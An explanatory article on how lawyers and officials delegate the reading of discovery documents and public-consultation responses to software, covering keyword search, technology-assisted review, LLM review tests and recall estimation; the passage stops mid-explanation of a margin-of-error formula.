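# Delegating the reading of legal cases and policy documents to software, and how far it could go

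## Why lawyers and officials hand over reading to software

A company in a lawsuit must search its own files for anything relevant to the dispute, and a ministry that asks the public for comments must find out what people wrote. Lawyers and officials often have more documents than they can read in the time available, so they give part of the reading to software. Increasingly, that software is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can follow written instructions to classify, summarise and draft.

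*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, shows how much material there can be to read. Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service allege that the company monopolised a market, according to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). The two sides are exchanging documents, and LinkedIn has to search the files of nineteen people. Two of those people have about 800 gigabytes between them, according to the judge's order, which eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026) quotes. If the other seventeen kept as much on average, the total would be 7.6 terabytes, though the judge wrote only of "multiple terabytes".

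Gigabytes are a poor guide to the number of emails, since one video can take up more space than a year of correspondence. For some lawsuits, though, a rough document count is available. Concho Resources, an oil company whose investors sued it for fraud, handed over hundreds of thousands of documents, including millions of pages of spreadsheets, according to Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2026). The company presumably searched through even more documents to find these.

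On the government side, the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry of England and Wales, put 73 questions to the public between 27 February and 23 April 2025. It counted 50,114 responses, of which 1,769 came through its website, by email or by post, and 48,345 came through campaigns that four organisations ran (Independent Water Commission, 2025). The Commission published its summary on 21 July, 89 days after the closing date.

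The Commission had help from Consult, a government tool that uses LLMs to sort responses by theme. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted all 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. According to the Commission, however, it used the tool only on written answers that followed its questionnaire. It dealt separately with 4,146 campaign responses that did not, and its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one.

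One word for this predicament is infoglut, which means more information than the people who must act on it can read. Its origin is uncertain. Wiktionary credits the American forecaster John Naisbitt with coining it in 1982 but gives no quotation from him. The earliest use it quotes is the title of a PC Magazine article of 12 June 1984, "A Scientific Database: Conquering Infoglut". Mark Andrejevic later used the word as the title of a 2013 book. Most writers treat it as a synonym for information overload, a phrase management scholars were already using in the 1960s. The narrower sense given above suits lawyers and officials better, because they can't simply ignore the surplus.

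### What discovery and consultation require

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must find relevant documents and hand them to the other. In the United States, one side sends a request, and the other must search the files it controls and produce every "responsive" document, meaning one that falls within the request. It may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice. The search must be proportionate to the case, so it need not be exhaustive. In England and Wales this stage is called disclosure, and Whittaker, in *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, expects the reasoning in the LinkedIn case to interest practitioners there too.

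Judges can set short deadlines. In one 2026 case, a judge gave the parties fourteen days from their first planning conference to name the people and data sources they would search, according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026). In another, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) ordered the plaintiffs to produce responsive documents from Elon Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX by 3 June. Courts also expect opposing parties to discuss their methods. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) told the parties to discuss in good faith how they would collect, search and review their files.

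If a reviewer misses an important document, the other side may lose the evidence that would have won its case, and it will probably never know. Sometimes the omission is discovered. In January 2026 Austin, who runs a news site on electronic discovery, reported a case in which a flawed software-assisted review led to deficient productions and then to sanctions. A reviewer can also hurt their own side by letting a privileged letter through to the opponent.

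A consultation is a government's formal request for public comments on a proposal. The American form for regulations is notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes written comments before it settles the final text. The water exercise was a call for evidence, which comes before there is a proposal to comment on, but this makes little difference to whoever has to read the replies. The British and Welsh governments were to consult on proposals afterwards, according to the UK government's *Independent Commission for Water*.

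The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult. Officials who do the work by hand read a portion of the responses, list the common themes, train a team on the list, and then mark the themes in every response. About 25 analysts need three months to read 30,000 responses and write the report, according to a government project description reproduced in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)*. That is roughly twenty responses per analyst per working day. At the same pace, such a team would have needed five months for the water responses. The comparison is crude, because campaign responses tend to repeat one another, but it shows why a commission with three months available would want to use software.

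The consequences of missing something are less clear-cut for officials than in a lawsuit. A ministry may press ahead with a flaw that one engineer pointed out on page nine of a submission. It may also end up in court. Black (2026), writing as a Welsh councillor in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, treats consultation as compulsory for any authority that wants to avoid legal challenges. He also relays a press report that the British health department received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on vaping and judged 76% of them fraudulent, submitted by bots that overwhelmingly opposed the restrictions. Among the rest, 79.6% supported the plans. If officials had counted every response, and every bot had opposed the plans, support would have been about 19%. Black's blog reports the story third-hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, a team that reads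 every response carefully can badly misjudge public opinion if it doesn't check who sent them.

### Five different jobs

Delegating this work to software can mean at least five things: having it find documents, classify them, summarise them, build an argument from them, or make a decision based on them. How far anyone can check the result depends a great deal on the task, because only some outputs can be compared with a known correct answer.

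Finding documents responsive to a request comes closest to having a correct answer. A lawyer who knows the request can judge whether an email falls within it, so a checker can label a sample by hand and count the software's errors. Lawyers will disagree about borderline documents, but they usually agree about most of the collection. The correct answer is less clear when classifying public comments by theme. The Incubator for AI scores Consult against the themes that a human reviewer chose, but acknowledges in a footnote to its evaluation that nothing makes the reviewer's label the correct one. It falls back on measuring how far two people agree with each other and checking whether the software does at least as well.

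There is more or less no answer key for checking a summary. Canada's innovation ministry used four LLMs to read the replies to its 2025 consultation on AI strategy, some 64,600 responses to 26 questions. It reported a success rate of at least 90% in categorising them but, as BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out, did not explain how it had determined success. The ministry also had AI analyse 32 papers and reports from its expert committee. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, put the same papers through two commercial chatbots and got a noticeably blunter picture. The experts had complained that Canada was slow and failed to turn research into business, while the official summary set out balanced priorities. The disagreement between the machine summaries doesn't show which is right, and the softening may have come from officials'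 editing as easily as from the software. Geist's complaint is stronger because anyone could check it against the experts' papers, which the ministry had published. The ministry had not published the public's responses.

Arguments are even harder to grade, since competent lawyers on opposite sides can build good ones from the same file. Yet people have long delegated this job too. *PLAID*, a 1995 paper by Bench-Capon and Staniford on a prototype for preparing government briefings, starts from the familiar situation of a senior person who must take a position on a question, lacks the time to research it and has a junior write the brief. Decisions also have no answer key, and they raise the further question of who was entitled to make them.

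In practice, the jobs overlap. Labeling a document "not responsive" classifies it, but also determines whether the other side will ever see it. *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* (Robey-Phillips and Solinger, 2026) describes LinkedIn's disclosure that its LLM tool, Relativity aiR, was making the final decisions on responsiveness while people checked samples. The company had in effect delegated thousands of small decisions to the tool.

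Lawyers who hand over reading to software remain responsible for how well it is done, even if the software does all of it. Federal rules still attach a certification to every discovery response that a lawyer signs, as Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* notes, and the same would hold if a junior had done the reading. People who represent themselves are responsible too. In December 2026 a Kansas judge ruled that a defendant had broken a confidentiality order by giving an AI agent access to a folder of his opponent's files, though he argued that he never uploaded anything, according to Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*.

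### Scoring a selection

When there is an answer key, scoring relies mostly on three numbers. Suppose a collection contains 100 relevant documents, and the software selects 120 documents, 80 of which are relevant.

Recall is the share of all relevant items that the process found: 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of the selected items that are relevant: 80 out of 120, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

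F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

An ordinary average would give almost the same figure here, but F1 uses the harmonic mean because an ordinary average can look respectable even when one of the two numbers is terrible. If the software selects every document in a collection of 10,000, recall is 1.00 and precision is 0.01. The ordinary average is then 0.51, while F1 is 0.02.

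The same formula works for themes. If a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in a response and the software finds only A and B, precision is 1.00, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.80. The Incubator for AI calculates a score like this for each response and averages the scores.

F1 gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which lawyers generally do not. In the first example, somebody spends an afternoon reading the 40 irrelevant documents, but the 20 missing ones might include the email that decides the case. In all three numbers, that email counts the same as a routine copy of some minutes. In a real collection, unlike in the example, nobody knows how many relevant documents there are, so reviewers have to estimate recall from samples.

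### From keywords to language models

"Reading" is a loose word for what an LLM does with a document. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a step called attention adjusts a token's numbers according to the tokens before it, so "bank" in a loan agreement ends up with different numbers from "bank" in a flood report. From the final layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a lawyer wants a label, the input is written instructions plus the document, and the output is a few tokens such as "not responsive", often after the model has generated intermediate steps. Reviewing a case does not normally change the model, so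 nothing carries over from one document to the next unless the software puts it into the input. The model therefore labels an email containing "do it the way we discussed" from those words and whatever context the lawyers supplied. The same procedure can produce a fluent sentence that the document does not support.

Before LLMs, lawyers used simpler tools, starting with keyword search, which researchers tested in a well-known 1980s study. Next came classifiers that learn from examples. Lawyers mark some documents as relevant or not, and the software predicts how they would mark the rest. A federal judge in New York approved this method, called technology-assisted review (TAR), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. An LLM can work from written instructions without any marked examples, and DLA Piper (2026) reads the LinkedIn ruling as an extension of the line of cases that began with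 *Da Silva Moore*. Governments followed later. According to the UK government, Consult was first used live on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which received just over 2,000 responses. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments so that its staff can compare them faster. Lawyers still use the older tools, and A&O Shearman's *AI In EDiscovery* (2026) advises combining them with the new ones. LinkedIn proposed to run 25 keyword searches first and give the LLM only the documents they found. The judge allowed this, partly because running several terabytes through the LLM would have cost so much.

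## Sorting the documents in a legal case

LinkedIn's plan to use keyword searches and then an LLM covers two steps of a longer process. A company's lawyers first collect files from the people and systems likely to hold evidence. They remove duplicates, narrow the rest with search terms, write down what counts as responsive, and label each remaining document against that standard. Then they separate out the privileged documents and produce the other responsive ones. A relevant document dropped early never reaches the people or software that might have recognised its relevance later.

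A large American lawsuit can involve from one million to more than 100 million files and messages, according to *Beyond the Bar* (Omrani, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study by staff of the software company Relativity and the consultancy Redgrave Data. The files arrive over months or years, and reviewers often start work before they have all of them.

Removing duplicates is the easiest step. Software calculates a hash for each file, a short string of characters that depends on the file's entire contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so reviewers can label one copy and apply the label to all of them. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so lawyers need tools that compare the text itself to group near-duplicates, such as successive drafts of a contract. The software should still record who held each copy, because an executive's receipt of a memo may matter more than its contents.

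### What search terms miss

Next, lawyers usually narrow the collection with search terms, for example by keeping only the documents that contain both "accident" and the name of a factory. Such searches can miss far more than the people using them suspect, as Blair and Maron found in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). They worked with the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The defence had just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in an IBM search system. Two lawyers wrote requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer confirmed in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant believing that the searches had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

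For 40 of the requests, Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not found, and the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from. On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents, with a range of 3% to 79% across requests. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers sampled only the parts of the database where they expected to find relevant documents.

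The main problem was that people used different words for the same thing. The lawyers had looked for documents about an accident by searching for that word together with some names. People who were critical of what had happened did call it an accident, but those who might have been to blame wrote "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. The researchers also searched for a piece of engineering called "trap correction" and found that it was also called "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They stopped after more than 40 hours only because they had run out of time. The lawyers had little reason to suspect that they were missing documents, because about 79% of the ones they received were relevant and they never saw the ones their searches had missed.

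Adding search terms can make things worse. Some single words brought up more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers required a second or third word as well. For a two-word search to find a document, the searcher has to think of both words and the document has to contain both. Blair and Maron illustrate this with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 that the searcher uses each word, and 0.7 and 0.6 that a relevant document contains it:

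0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126

The search would find about one relevant document in eight. With five words and a probability of 0.7 at all ten points, recall falls to about 0.03. This calculation assumes that words appear independently, which they rarely do. A report about a brake failure, for example, probably contains both "brake" and "failure". Real searches therefore miss fewer relevant documents than the formula predicts, although requiring another word can never raise recall.

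The study covers one lawsuit and the software of the time. Salton (1986), a computer scientist whose own earlier tests had favoured full-text search, considered the IBM system typical of that software, but thought that weighting the search terms better might have helped. Lawyers can now test their terms on a sample first, and 20% is probably too pessimistic for a search tested this way.

Even a good search caps everything that follows. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 responsive documents, and the search terms keep 80% of them. A classifier then finds 88% of the 8,000 that remain, which is 7,040. Overall recall is

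0.80 × 0.88 = 0.704

or about 70%. Of the 2,960 missing documents, 2,000 had gone before the classifier started, and a perfect classifier could not have raised recall above 80%. A lawyer who checks only the documents that passed the search will nonetheless measure 88%. To avoid this mistake, the lawyer has to sample the discarded documents too, or else skip the search terms and pay to classify everything.

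### The written standard and manual review

Before anyone can label documents, senior lawyers have to define what "responsive" means in the case. They write a review protocol, a set of instructions that can run from a few pages to several dozen and usually includes background on the dispute. Redgrave LLP, an American law firm, gives an example from a test on documents about the marketing of opioids. To count as responsive, a document had to contain evidence that bore on compliance with the company's legal obligations. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough, which someone who had read only the request could easily miss.

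In a manual review, junior or contract lawyers read the documents one at a time and apply the protocol. A large case may involve dozens or even hundreds of these reviewers. They often mark other things on the same pass, such as which issue a document concerns, whether it might be privileged and whether it contains medical or personal information. When they are unsure, they ask the senior lawyers, who may then amend the protocol. More experienced reviewers usually re-read between 5% and 15% of each person's work, according to *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (*Journal of Technology Law & Policy*, 2026), by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, some of them Relativity employees.

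First-level human review isn't a very good gold standard. In the live lawsuit that Omrani and colleagues studied, senior lawyers re-examined a sample of 547 documents. The researchers estimated from this sample that the first-level team had found only 55% of the responsive documents, although 91% of those it selected were responsive. Later checks in the same case may have caught some of the missed documents.

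Sorting documents is difficult partly because careful readers disagree about which ones are relevant. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Ellen Voorhees had three people judge the same documents. Of the documents that at least one judge in a pair called relevant, both judges called 42% to 49% relevant, depending on the pair. Two people can therefore agree about most of a collection and still disagree about half of the documents that either considers relevant.

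Manual review needs the least preparation but the most supervision. Its cost rises with every document, so it suits small collections of a few thousand files. It also suits documents that software handles badly, such as handwritten notes, and lawyers may insist on it for the files of senior executives.

### Continuous active learning

In the older version of technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers code a set of training documents, check the software's predictions against a separate set that they have coded themselves, and add training documents until the predictions are good enough. The training then stops and people read down the ranked list to a cut-off. Continuous active learning (CAL) doesn't have a separate training stage:

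1. Reviewers code a few documents to start with, either a random sample or some they already know to be responsive.
2. A classifier learns from these and gives every other document a score.
3. Reviewers code the documents with the highest scores.
4. The classifier retrains on all the decisions so far and scores the rest again.
5. Reviewers and software repeat steps 3 and 4 until responsive documents become rare enough to stop.

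A simple classifier of this kind treats a document as a list of word frequencies:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here x₁ is the frequency of the first word, w₁ is the weight the classifier has learned for it, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the document is responsive. Training adjusts the weights so that p is high for documents that reviewers marked responsive and low for the others.

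Conspirators in a price-fixing case might call their meetings "book club". No lawyer would think to search for that, but once reviewers have marked two or three emails that mention it as responsive, the weight for "club" rises and the other emails move up the queue. CAL can therefore overcome some of the problems that Blair and Maron found. But a reviewer has to come across one of these emails first. If a second group of conspirators called their meetings "choir practice", and their emails had little else in common with anything marked responsive, those emails could stay at the bottom of the queue until the end. For this reason, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend occasionally sampling low-ranked documents, and say that good tools also mix some random documents into the queue.

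It is less obvious when to stop. Reviewers often go by how many responsive documents they are still finding. If the last thousand documents contained five, finding the next one will take about 200 readings, or more than an hour for someone who reads three documents a minute. Whether that is worth it depends on the case. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion*, in its 2024 survey of stopping methods, contrasts such rules of thumb with rules that have a formal statistical guarantee. Some methods also change which documents reviewers see, so they don't work with every CAL tool. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, improved one existing rule by adding information from a second classifier, without extra coding by people. They tested it on several collections, including legal ones.

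The amount of reading CAL requires depends mainly on how many documents are responsive, because people read all of those plus some near misses. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out that adding a million irrelevant documents to a collection would hardly change the amount of reading. CAL suits a large collection with few responsive documents, especially if the lawyers want a person to see everything before it goes out. It saves much less reading if a third of the collection is responsive.

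Cormack and Grossman, who developed CAL, also have a version for when people can't read all the responsive documents. In scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL), reviewers code only a fixed sample, which was 2,000 documents in their 2026 paper. The software chooses the sample statistically, gives the documents different weights, and uses them to train the classifier and estimate how many responsive documents lie above each possible cut-off. Lawyers can then pick a cut-off, and the software labels the rest of the collection without anyone reading it. At three documents a minute, the coding takes about eleven hours, however large the collection is. Training took eight seconds on an ordinary computer, after less than an hour spent converting the documents into numbers. Cormack and Grossman also reanalysed a Redgrave comparison and found S-CAL about as accurate as an LLM tool. They were assessing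 their own method, though they used another firm's data.

Omrani and colleagues report that even with TAR, lawyers still commonly read hundreds of thousands of documents in large cases, and that early hopes of big savings have faded somewhat. One reason is that the parties argue about how much of the training to reveal, because the training documents include irrelevant ones that the other side has no legal right to see.

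### The TREC experiments

The best-known evidence for TAR comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research exercises run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2009 its organisers gave teams 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron, along with an invented lawsuit and seven requests for documents. A senior lawyer volunteered to interpret each request. To score the teams, law students and contract lawyers labelled samples of the documents. Teams could appeal against any label, and the senior lawyer made the final decision.

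Grossman and Cormack realised they could also use the corrected labels to score the people who had done the first round of labelling. They compared these reviewers with two teams, from the company H5 and the University of Waterloo, which had handled five of the requests between them. The two teams averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, after reading between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection for each request. Waterloo spent about 118 hours on its four requests, while reading the whole collection once, at three documents a minute, would have taken more than 4,600 hours.

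The manual reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents, depending on the request. JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case* reports that manual and software-assisted review had similar recall, but software-assisted review had far better precision. It adds that only 4% of the missed documents were of debatable relevance, and most of the rest were plain mistakes.

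There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. Cormack was on the Waterloo team, so he was comparing his own work with other people's. The scoring also depended on appeals. Teams had an incentive to challenge labels that counted against them, and wrong labels that nobody challenged stayed wrong. The paper acknowledges that it assumes the teams appealed diligently.

The two teams also worked differently. Waterloo used a search engine and then an active-learning system adapted from a spam filter, and a person looked at every document it produced. H5 wrote large numbers of narrow searches, each meant to catch a few relevant documents and almost nothing else, and kept measuring and correcting them. H5 reached 76% recall with searches, the technique that had done badly in Blair and Maron's study. Constant measurement may have mattered as much as the choice of software.

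Later rounds had similar results. The organisers' overview of the 2011 exercise, as quoted by the software vendor CloudNine, called the assisted reviews "far more cost-effective than manual review". The judge in *Da Silva Moore* (2012) could rely on several such studies. They established that lawyers can do a respectable job without reading every document, although the manual reviewers that the assisted reviews beat had not done very well.

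### LLM review

LLM review uses the review protocol instead of coded examples. In Omrani and colleagues' prototype, software copied parts of the protocol into a prompt, the written instructions for the model, including the definition of responsiveness, the people and terms involved, and the issues in dispute. The prompt omitted the sections on privilege and personal data, which a human reader can ignore but might have distracted the model. The software then sent the model the same prompt with each document in turn.

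The prompt asked first for passages that suggested the document was responsive, then for reasons for and against, and finally for a score. The order matters because the reasons become part of the input from which the model computes the score. A score of 1 meant not responsive, 2 borderline, 3 responsive and 4 very responsive. With GPT-4, a 2023 model, the researchers estimated 96% recall and 60% precision, while the first-level team had reached 55% recall and 91% precision on the same documents. The senior lawyers who judged the sample could see both sets of labels, which may have influenced them. The researchers all worked either for Relativity, which was developing a product from the prototype, or for Redgrave Data.

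The prompt rarely works well on the first attempt. Ahmadia and colleagues divide the work into three stages. Experts first try the prompt on a small, varied set of documents, read the model's explanations, and rewrite the parts of the prompt that caused errors. They then measure recall and precision on a fresh random sample of around 1,000 documents. If the results are good enough, they run the prompt on the whole collection; otherwise, they revise it again. The person who writes the prompt should not see the documents in the final test. If the prompt, the model or the mix of documents changes later, the team may need to test again.

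A team can also fit a prompt too closely to the examples used to write it. EDRM's *Case Study* (2025) describes a project to sort documents into nine overlapping sub-topics, where training people to do the work would have taken a lot of senior lawyers' time. According to eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025), the lawyers used three sets of test documents. They wrote the prompt with one set and used another to check whether it captured the idea or only the wording of the examples. The third was a random sample from the collection, used to get a rough idea of how the prompt would do in practice. The sets were too small for reliable percentages, so the lawyers counted the errors instead. The prompts did well on issues that called for close reading, but less well on issues with a rule attached, such as a date range or a requirement to mention both a certain company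 and a certain subject.

LLM review needs a few experts who can put the standard into words, rather than many people who can apply it. The preparation costs about the same for ten thousand documents as for a million, but the software has to process every document, and vendors often charge for each one. The total can be hard to predict. When Cormack and Grossman asked Relativity how many documents a subscription to its LLM tool covered and what extra ones cost, the company declined to tell them. Cormack and Grossman also complain that the tool offers only two practical cut-offs, including or excluding borderline documents, whereas S-CAL lets lawyers choose any point on a ranked list. However, an LLM can give reasons and point to passages, which helps whoever is correcting the prompt. The reasons don't always accurately describe how the model arrived at the label, so they can't replace a test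 on a sample.

All this makes LLM review attractive when the standard is subtle, the documents are mostly ordinary text and time is short. Many lawyers have preferred to start with uses where less is at stake. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026), published before the LinkedIn ruling, predicted that people would keep making the final calls on responsiveness that year because no court had yet approved leaving them to software. It predicted faster adoption for reviewing documents received from the other side. A lawyer who does that badly may miss something useful, but doesn't have to certify the result to a court. Reed Smith's *Well, it's Groundhog Day again…* reports that lawyers now routinely use LLM tools early in a case to summarise documents and group related ones.

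### A test on 1,600 documents

One of the more detailed public tests of LLM review appeared in 2026 in the University of Florida's *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*. Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, lawyers at Redgrave LLP, took 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments, from a closed case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The lawyers ran Relativity's LLM tool, which they understood to use a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, with a prompt based on the instructions given to the original reviewers.

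The team refined the prompt on batches of 50 documents. In the first batch, the tool and the original reviewers disagreed about six documents, and the people who settled the disagreements sided with the tool on five. The team also noticed the tool was treating certain industry terms as proof of responsiveness, and twice rewrote the prompt to stop this. Two lawyers who had led the original review then coded all 1,600 documents from scratch, with instructions not to defer to the tool or the earlier reviewers.

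These two lawyers found 559 responsive documents. The tool had labelled 554 documents responsive, 469 of them correctly, so recall was 469/559 (83.9%) and precision was 469/554 (84.7%). It had also put 368 documents in a "borderline" category. Counting these as responsive too raises recall to 96.2% but cuts precision to 58.4%.

Only 10 of the 90 documents that the tool missed were among the 600 it had labelled not relevant. Another 69 were in the borderline pile, 9 were among the 16 that it failed to process, and 2 were in a category for junk. This suggests that people could find most of the missed documents with little effort by reading the borderline pile. They would have to read 368 documents to find the 69, or roughly five for each one. If they made no mistakes, recall would be 96.2% and precision about 86%. The documents that the tool failed to process are also worth reading, since more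 than half of them were responsive.

The headline numbers probably overstate the tool's performance, for two reasons. First, before choosing the sample, the team removed about 6% of the documents because they had no text, too little or too much. If those were as likely to be responsive as the others, and nobody read them, recall for the whole collection would be about 79%. Second, 35% of the sample was responsive, which is unusually high. In the 2009 TREC exercise, the share was between 0.3% and 1.5%. The tool wrongly selected 85 of the 1,041 irrelevant documents, or 8%. In a collection of 10,000 documents of which 500 are responsive, a tool with the same error rates would select about 420 documents correctly and 776 wrongly, so precision would be only 35%. Actual precision might be higher, because a collection with a smaller share of responsive documents probably contains more documents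 that are easy to reject.

The tool did less well at issue coding, or marking which of several legal issues a document concerns. The team tested the ten most common issues. In 380 of the 1,600 documents, the tool and the original reviewers disagreed on at least one issue. The lawyers who settled the disagreements sided entirely with the tool on 44% of these documents, entirely with the reviewers on 33%, and partly with each on the rest. So the original reviewers were not very reliable either, but the tool's results varied greatly from one issue to another.

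One issue covered only documents from 2023, but the tool received the text of each document without its date. It selected 93 documents, of which 17 were correct (18% precision). On another issue, where most of the evidence was in spreadsheets and charts, it selected 23 documents, while the reviewers selected 57. It did much better on a third issue, where all 50 of its selections were correct and it missed 11 documents. That is 82% recall, although the article's table lists 75%. The recall figures for all the issues may be too high, because nobody checked the documents on which the tool and the original reviewers had agreed.

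The tool failed altogether on the company's workpapers, a standard type of document in its industry. Their context was on separate cover pages, which the tool treated as unrelated files. It had trouble telling a blank form from a completed one, and it could not tell whether a box had been ticked, because other software had lost the ticks when extracting the text. The team gave up on using it for workpapers after trying a sample of 50.

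GPT-4o's successors would probably make fewer errors of interpretation, but many of the failures had little to do with the model's capability. No model can work out the year of an undated document if nothing in the text indicates it, or recover a tick that isn't in its input. GPT-4o could process images, but the tool gave it only text. Lawyers could fix some of these problems without a better model by filtering on dates beforehand or by joining each cover page to its document, as Keeling and colleagues suggest.

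### Separating privileged documents

The last sorting step is to remove privileged documents, which has been harder for software. What an email is about usually shows whether it is responsive. Privilege often depends on who wrote the email, in what role, and who else received it, so the same words may be privileged in one message and not in another. A lawyer's email about lunch isn't privileged, and a lawyer's advice to a client can lose its protection if someone copies in an outsider.

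Missing a privileged document also does more harm than missing a responsive one. If 10,000 documents in a collection of 500,000 were privileged, a tool with 95% recall would let 500 of them through. That recall would be excellent in a search for responsive documents, where lawyers commonly accept 70% to 75%. But any of those 500 might contain an explanation by the company's own lawyers of why it is likely to lose. American courts can order that an accidental release does not waive privilege and that the other side must return the document, but the other side may have read it by then.

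Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) gives a lawyer's account of using an LLM tool for privilege review in an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents. The tool needed no prompt, but a lawyer at the firm spent almost two weeks working out which side each law firm, lawyer and outside party in the documents was on, because an email that includes an ally can stay privileged, while including an opponent can destroy the privilege. The tool used this information to sort the documents into categories.

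The tool was designed to flag potentially privileged documents broadly, so people had a lot to check. They sampled both the documents it had labelled privileged and those it had not, and checked borderline ones more carefully, such as messages to a lawyer that didn't seem to ask for advice, or documents full of legal language that involved no lawyer. The tool's categories helped the author decide what to check first, but its written explanations were not much use.

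The author puts the saving at about 75%, compared with an estimate of what contract lawyers would have charged to read everything. That is one person's figure for one case, and the account doesn't report recall, so it's unclear how many privileged documents the method missed. Not every case would save as much. The tool charges per document, which adds up in a very large collection, and two weeks of preparation is hard to justify for a small one. A conventional classifier may then be better value.

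The documents left after this go to the other side. Handing over too many can also backfire, though a lawyer with doubts about some of them might think it safer than hiding something. In a 2010 case that Grossman and Cormack cite, *Mt. Hawley v. Felman*, a company had handed over at least 30% more documents than it needed to, and the judge counted this among the reasons for finding that it had waived privilege.

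## Estimating what a document review missed

Once reviewers and software have sorted a collection, the lawyers have to decide whether the result is complete enough to hand over. They can't know how many responsive documents they missed without reading everything, so they estimate the number from a sample.

### Sampling the whole collection

The most direct method starts with a random sample of the whole collection, both the documents the review selected and those it set aside. An expert on the case reads the sample without seeing the earlier labels. The lawyers then estimate recall as the share of the documents the expert called responsive that the review had also selected.

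A comparison that Redgrave LLP published in June 2026 makes a good worked example. Its lawyers ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents. In the first, an LLM tool labelled every document from written instructions. The second was a managed review, in which a classifier chose what to show next and a team of contract reviewers did the labelling. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. Cormack and Grossman, who reanalysed the data, give recall and precision for both reviews, and their percentages imply these counts:

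| | LLM review | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, out of 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 64/73 = 87.7% | 47/73 = 64.4% |
| Precision | 64/224 = 28.6% | 47/120 = 39.2% |
| F1 score | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Elusion | 9/776 = 1.2% | 26/880 = 3.0% |

Richness is the share of a collection that is responsive. In the sample, 73 of 1,000 documents were responsive, or 7.3%, which suggests about 3,300 in the full collection of 45,004. Elusion is the share of the set-aside documents that are responsive. The managed review set aside 880 documents in the sample, and 26 of them were responsive.

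The managed review has the higher F1 score, even though it missed almost three times as many documents, because F1 gives equal weight to missing a relevant document and including an irrelevant one.

Elusion can mislead even more. A figure of 3% sounds reassuring, and it does mean that only about one in 34 of the set-aside documents was responsive. But the set-aside pile was so large that those documents made up 36% of everything responsive. The relationship is

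elusion = richness × (1 − recall) / share of the collection set aside

which for the managed review gives 0.073 × 0.356 / 0.88 = 0.030. A lawyer who set aside the entire collection would have had an elusion of only 7.3%. In a collection where 1% of documents are responsive, a review that found nothing at all would have an elusion of 1%, slightly better than the LLM tool managed here. Elusion can fairly compare two reviews of the same collection, but it reveals very little unless the reader also knows the richness.

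Another random sample would have given somewhat different figures. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The recall interval runs from 77.9% to 94.2% for the LLM tool and from 52.3% to 75.3% for the managed review. The lower end for the LLM tool is the true recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of finding 64 or more of the 73. The two recall intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to luck in drawing the sample. The precision intervals do overlap, at 22.8% to 35.0% and 30.4% to 48.4%.

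These ranges are wide for a sample of 1,000 because recall depends only on the 73 responsive documents in it. A rough formula for the margin of error is

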